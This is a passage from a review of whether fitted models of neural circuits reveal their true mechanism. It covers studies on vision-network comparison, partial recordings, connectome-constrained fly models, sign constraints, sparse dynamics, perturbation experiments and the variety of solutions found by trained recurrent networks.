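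Models of this kind are sloppy, as described earlier. Systems biologists have often welcomed this because they can make good predictions with a sloppy model without measuring every rate. Gelens and colleagues agree that such models can predict well, but point out that sloppiness also makes a good fit weak evidence about mechanism. They add that replacing hand-written equations with a neural network usually makes the problem worse, because a more flexible model has more ways to fit the data.

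### Testing the methods on known networks

Researchers can check a method for studying brains by applying it to a system they already understand. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) applied this check to the common practice of ranking artificial vision networks by how well they predict neurons' responses. On recordings from the monkey visual cortex, very different architectures had almost the same scores, with a standard deviation across networks of about 0.02 in three of the four areas. In the fourth, V1, the networks that did best had known properties of V1 built into them.

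Han and colleagues then replaced the monkey with one of six known networks, which included convolutional, recurrent and transformer architectures. They sampled 3,000 units from each layer of this network and recorded their responses to 3,200 images. Conditions were better than in any real experiment because there was no noise and the correct architecture was always among the candidates.

The first method was linear regression, which predicts each target unit from a candidate's activity. It usually picked the right architecture but failed for several layers in three of the six targets. In one case, the best match for ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, was the recurrent network CORnet-S. If ResNet18 had been a brain area, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that it relied on recurrent connections. The second method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities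 between inputs in the two networks. It picked the right architecture every time, although sometimes by a small margin. The margin grew when Han and colleagues included all the target's units, and natural images separated the candidates better than textures and noise.

No candidate network is an exact copy of the brain, so a more realistic question is whether these methods can identify the right broad class of network. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers, none of them identical to the target. When the target was the convolutional network ResNet34, the two classes' scores did not differ significantly in 7 of its 18 layers with CKA and 6 with regression. Scores also varied so much within each class that the answer could depend on which networks a researcher included.

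The scores may also be close to their ceiling. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the monkey recordings at least as well as it predicted a second AlexNet trained from a different seed. A high score of this kind is evidence that two systems have similar activity, but it is weak evidence about their architecture and no evidence about individual connection strengths.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated zebrafish circuit. An automated search guided by a language model found models with state-of-the-art accuracy on test data, but these models failed on new kinds of stimuli. Given information about the circuit's structure, the search could recover the mechanism. The paper therefore recommends building wiring data into models of real recordings and testing those models on unfamiliar stimuli.

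### Recording only some of the neurons

A model fitted to recordings from only some of a circuit's neurons can have the wrong mechanism, even when everything else about the model is right. Qian and colleagues built two artificial circuits that add up an input over time, as a brain might when it accumulates evidence for a decision. The first was a line attractor, in which feedback between neurons holds the activity wherever the input has left it. The second was a feedforward chain, which has no such feedback and retains the input only while the signal passes from stage to stage.

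They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions to each recording. Both models fitted the recorded activity excellently. To identify line attractors, they used an existing score, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the model's slowest time constant to its second slowest. Earlier work treated scores above 1 as evidence of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, which means that the slowest time constant was more than 64 times the next. The score correctly indicated a line attractor in the first circuit but wrongly indicated one in the second.

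A smaller case shows why this happens. Suppose D neurons form a chain, and each receives the activity of the one before it plus random noise. Without input, a neuron's activity decays with time constant τ. We record only the last neuron and fit a student with a single neuron that can excite itself. The formula that Qian and colleagues derive for unlimited recording time, with no penalty on the weights, gives the following results.

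| Neurons in the chain | Student's self-excitation | Student's time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | τ |
| 10 | 0.72 | 3.5τ |
| 100 | 0.91 | 11τ |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 36τ |

No neuron in the chain excites itself. The last neuron's activity changes slowly because the signal has passed through many others, but a one-neuron student can produce slow changes only by exciting itself. If the student has the same noise as the teacher, its activity also has exactly the same variance as the recorded neuron's, so checking the variance would not reveal the mistake. More recording time would not help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. With recordings from every neuron, the same formula gives the teacher's weights exactly.

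A student network fitted to partial recordings can still recover the teacher's mechanism. Qian and colleagues prove that the student recovers an approximate line attractor when the teacher is a line attractor network with symmetric connections. In nonlinear networks, however, they found students with stable states and repeating cycles that the teacher did not have. A line attractor in a fitted model could therefore come from fitting either a circuit that has one or a circuit that doesn't, and they recommend directly disturbing the neurons' activity to find out which.

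Researchers need large recordings even when they know the equations. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers an idealised case in which the researcher knows the true equations and the weights of every recorded neuron. The reconstructed dynamics can still differ greatly from the true ones if the recorded neurons are an extremely small sample. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested models on the classic equations for how a neuron fires, and found that recovering the equations' hidden states (the unrecorded variables) does not guarantee that a model has the right mechanism.

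### What a wiring diagram adds

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the fruit fly's motion-detection pathways with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The model would have had well over a million unknown weights, but using the connectome and assuming that neurons of the same type share the same properties left only 734 unknown parameters. These were each type's time constant and resting voltage, and one synapse strength for each connected pair of types.

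"Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system" describes 50 models trained to estimate motion in videos, without using any recordings of neural activity, and compares their predictions with 26 earlier studies of real flies. For all 32 cell types whose preference for increasing or decreasing light was known from experiments, the median prediction across the models was correct. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion. But the models differed in the values of their free parameters, so their success in predicting activity is not evidence that they found the fly's true cell properties.

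Some predictions of activity also differed between models. For one cell type, T4c, the models fell into three groups.

| T4c's preferred motion | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Upward (correct) | 5.297 |
| Downward | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The group with the correct answer had the lowest error, but the error of the group with the opposite answer was only 0.4% higher. A single measurement of T4c in a real fly can distinguish the two groups, and it also selects the models with the right responses in two of the cells that feed into T4c.

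Lappalainen and colleagues then ran a test with known answers. They built networks that classified handwritten digits, then trained student networks on the same task, giving them the wiring but not the connection strengths. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the median correlation between the activity of corresponding neurons was 0.85. At 80%, it was 0.38. Giving the students noisy estimates of the connection strengths raised the median correlation above 0.9 at every density.

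*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) addresses the cell properties that a connectome leaves out. In a talk about the theory, Beiran describes a teacher network and a student network with the same connectome but different cell and synapse properties. The connectome was often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task. However, according to the talk's abstract on the talk-listing site World Wide, recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove this ambiguity.

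Recording a few neurons can help recover a circuit's parameters. Suppose a signal passes through two neurons that multiply it by unknown gains g₁ and g₂. The output determines only the product g₁·g₂, as in the network a·b·x. Recording the first neuron gives g₁, and the output then gives g₂. In a larger circuit, though, a student network could match the teacher's activity and still have some cell properties wrong.

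### Known signs and missing connections

Biologists often know whether a neuron excites or inhibits the cells it connects to. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (Bagherian, Gornet et al., 2021) shows that this knowledge can make it possible to recover connection strengths from inputs and outputs alone. The theorem covers a layer of ReLU neurons with direct connections from the inputs to the outputs. If the signs are unknown, any neuron can be replaced by one with negated input weights, because the direct connections can make up the difference, which is linear. But if all the first-layer connections are excitatory, their weights cannot be negative, which rules out this replacement. The function then determines all the weights up to the order and positive scaling of the neurons, provided that every neuron affects the output and no two have proportional input weights.

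Bagherian and colleagues trained student networks on simulated circuits with a penalty that favours weights of zero. They found that the students recovered the correct weights only with sign constraints. They call these constraints necessary, but the theorem shows only that they are sufficient. The theorem also requires negative inputs, which neurons whose activity is never negative cannot provide. The researchers also applied the method to four types of cell in the mouse retina. For one type, it confirmed the accepted structure and suggested an extra component. For the other three, it produced hypotheses that experiments could check.

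Sparsity, the absence of most possible connections, is much less helpful when nobody knows which connections are missing. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2026), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, study systems in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the variables. If the weights are random and each has probability p of being zero, the probability that no single run can identify a system with n variables is at least

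1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − n·pⁿ·(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹

With ten variables, this is about 29% when p is 0.8 and 91% when p is 0.9, even with perfect, noise-free data. The main reason is that some variables receive no input, so they never change. Suppose x₁ stays at 2, x₂ stays at 3, and x₃ rises at a rate of 6. Either x₁ drives x₃ with weight 3, or x₂ drives it with weight 2. A wiring diagram that showed only one of these connections would identify the right explanation, so sparse wiring could help in the fly model even though it makes the weights harder to recover here.

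### Disturbing the circuit

An experimenter without a wiring diagram could settle the same question by raising x₁ to 4. The rate would double to 12 if x₁ drives x₃ and stay at 6 if x₂ does. Such interventions can also distinguish real circuits that normally behave alike. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons can shift their timing and so reveal the weights of individual connections.

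*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which data that include stimulation identify the dynamics of a circuit's unrecorded variables up to an affine transformation (a linear change of coordinates plus a shift). Such data can reveal how the circuit's activity evolves, but not how strong its synapses are, because many wirings can produce the same dynamics in different coordinates.

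Perturbations are also a demanding test of a fitted model. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares standard recurrent networks with networks that have separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons and produce spikes, as real neurons do. It tests how well they predict activity under optogenetics, which controls selected neurons with light. Some of the biological features improved these predictions, both in simulated data and in recordings from mice. Recovering aspects of a circuit's response to interventions is stronger evidence about mechanism than fitting undisturbed activity, but it doesn't establish individual connection strengths.

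### Whether hard tasks leave few solutions

A more optimistic argument is that few circuits can perform a hard task, so a feature that all successful networks share is likely to be present in the brain as well. The fly models offer some support, since those with lower task error also had more realistic motion tuning, with a correlation of 0.60. Prinz and colleagues likewise suggest that fewer of their circuits might still qualify if each had to keep working under the many chemical signals that alter the real circuit's rhythm.

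However, even a small number of solutions can differ greatly from one another. In the lobster model, the strictest requirement left only about one circuit in 32,000, yet most synapse strengths still covered their full range. The requirement did restrict the choice of pacemaker cell, which largely sets the speed of the rhythm. A harder task may therefore determine only the features it depends on directly.

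Recurrent networks trained on a single task also vary in some ways and agree in others. The parity networks of He and colleagues differed in how many units carried the answer. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions, but these fell into a handful of classes. Activity recorded during the trained stimuli partly predicted a network's class, so experimenters might be able to tell which class an animal's circuit belongs to.

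*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* measured how much parameters varied across a set of small recurrent networks that all produced the pyloric rhythm with the same order of events. Of the 15 parameters, 7 spanned more than 94% of their allowed range. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time* (2026), networks trained on one task also developed several internal structures, but the group of neurons behind one of the rhythms stayed relatively independent of the others in most runs. A feature that recurs across runs is a better candidate for a general mechanism than one found in a single network.

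Similarities between separately trained networks may still come from the training method rather than the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tested this by training networks one after another on standard neuroscience tasks, penalizing each new network when the activity of earlier ones could linearly predict its own. Ordinary networks typically store information in fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay constant over time. The networks trained with the penalty stored it in continuously changing patterns, and they sometimes performed better in difficult conditions they had not been trained on.

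The tasks therefore did not require fixed points, even though ordinary training usually produces them. Brains might tend toward the same simple solutions as ordinary training, in which case the usual agreement between networks would still be informative about brains. Neural recordings could test this, because solutions with and without fixed points predict different activity while an animal holds something in memory.
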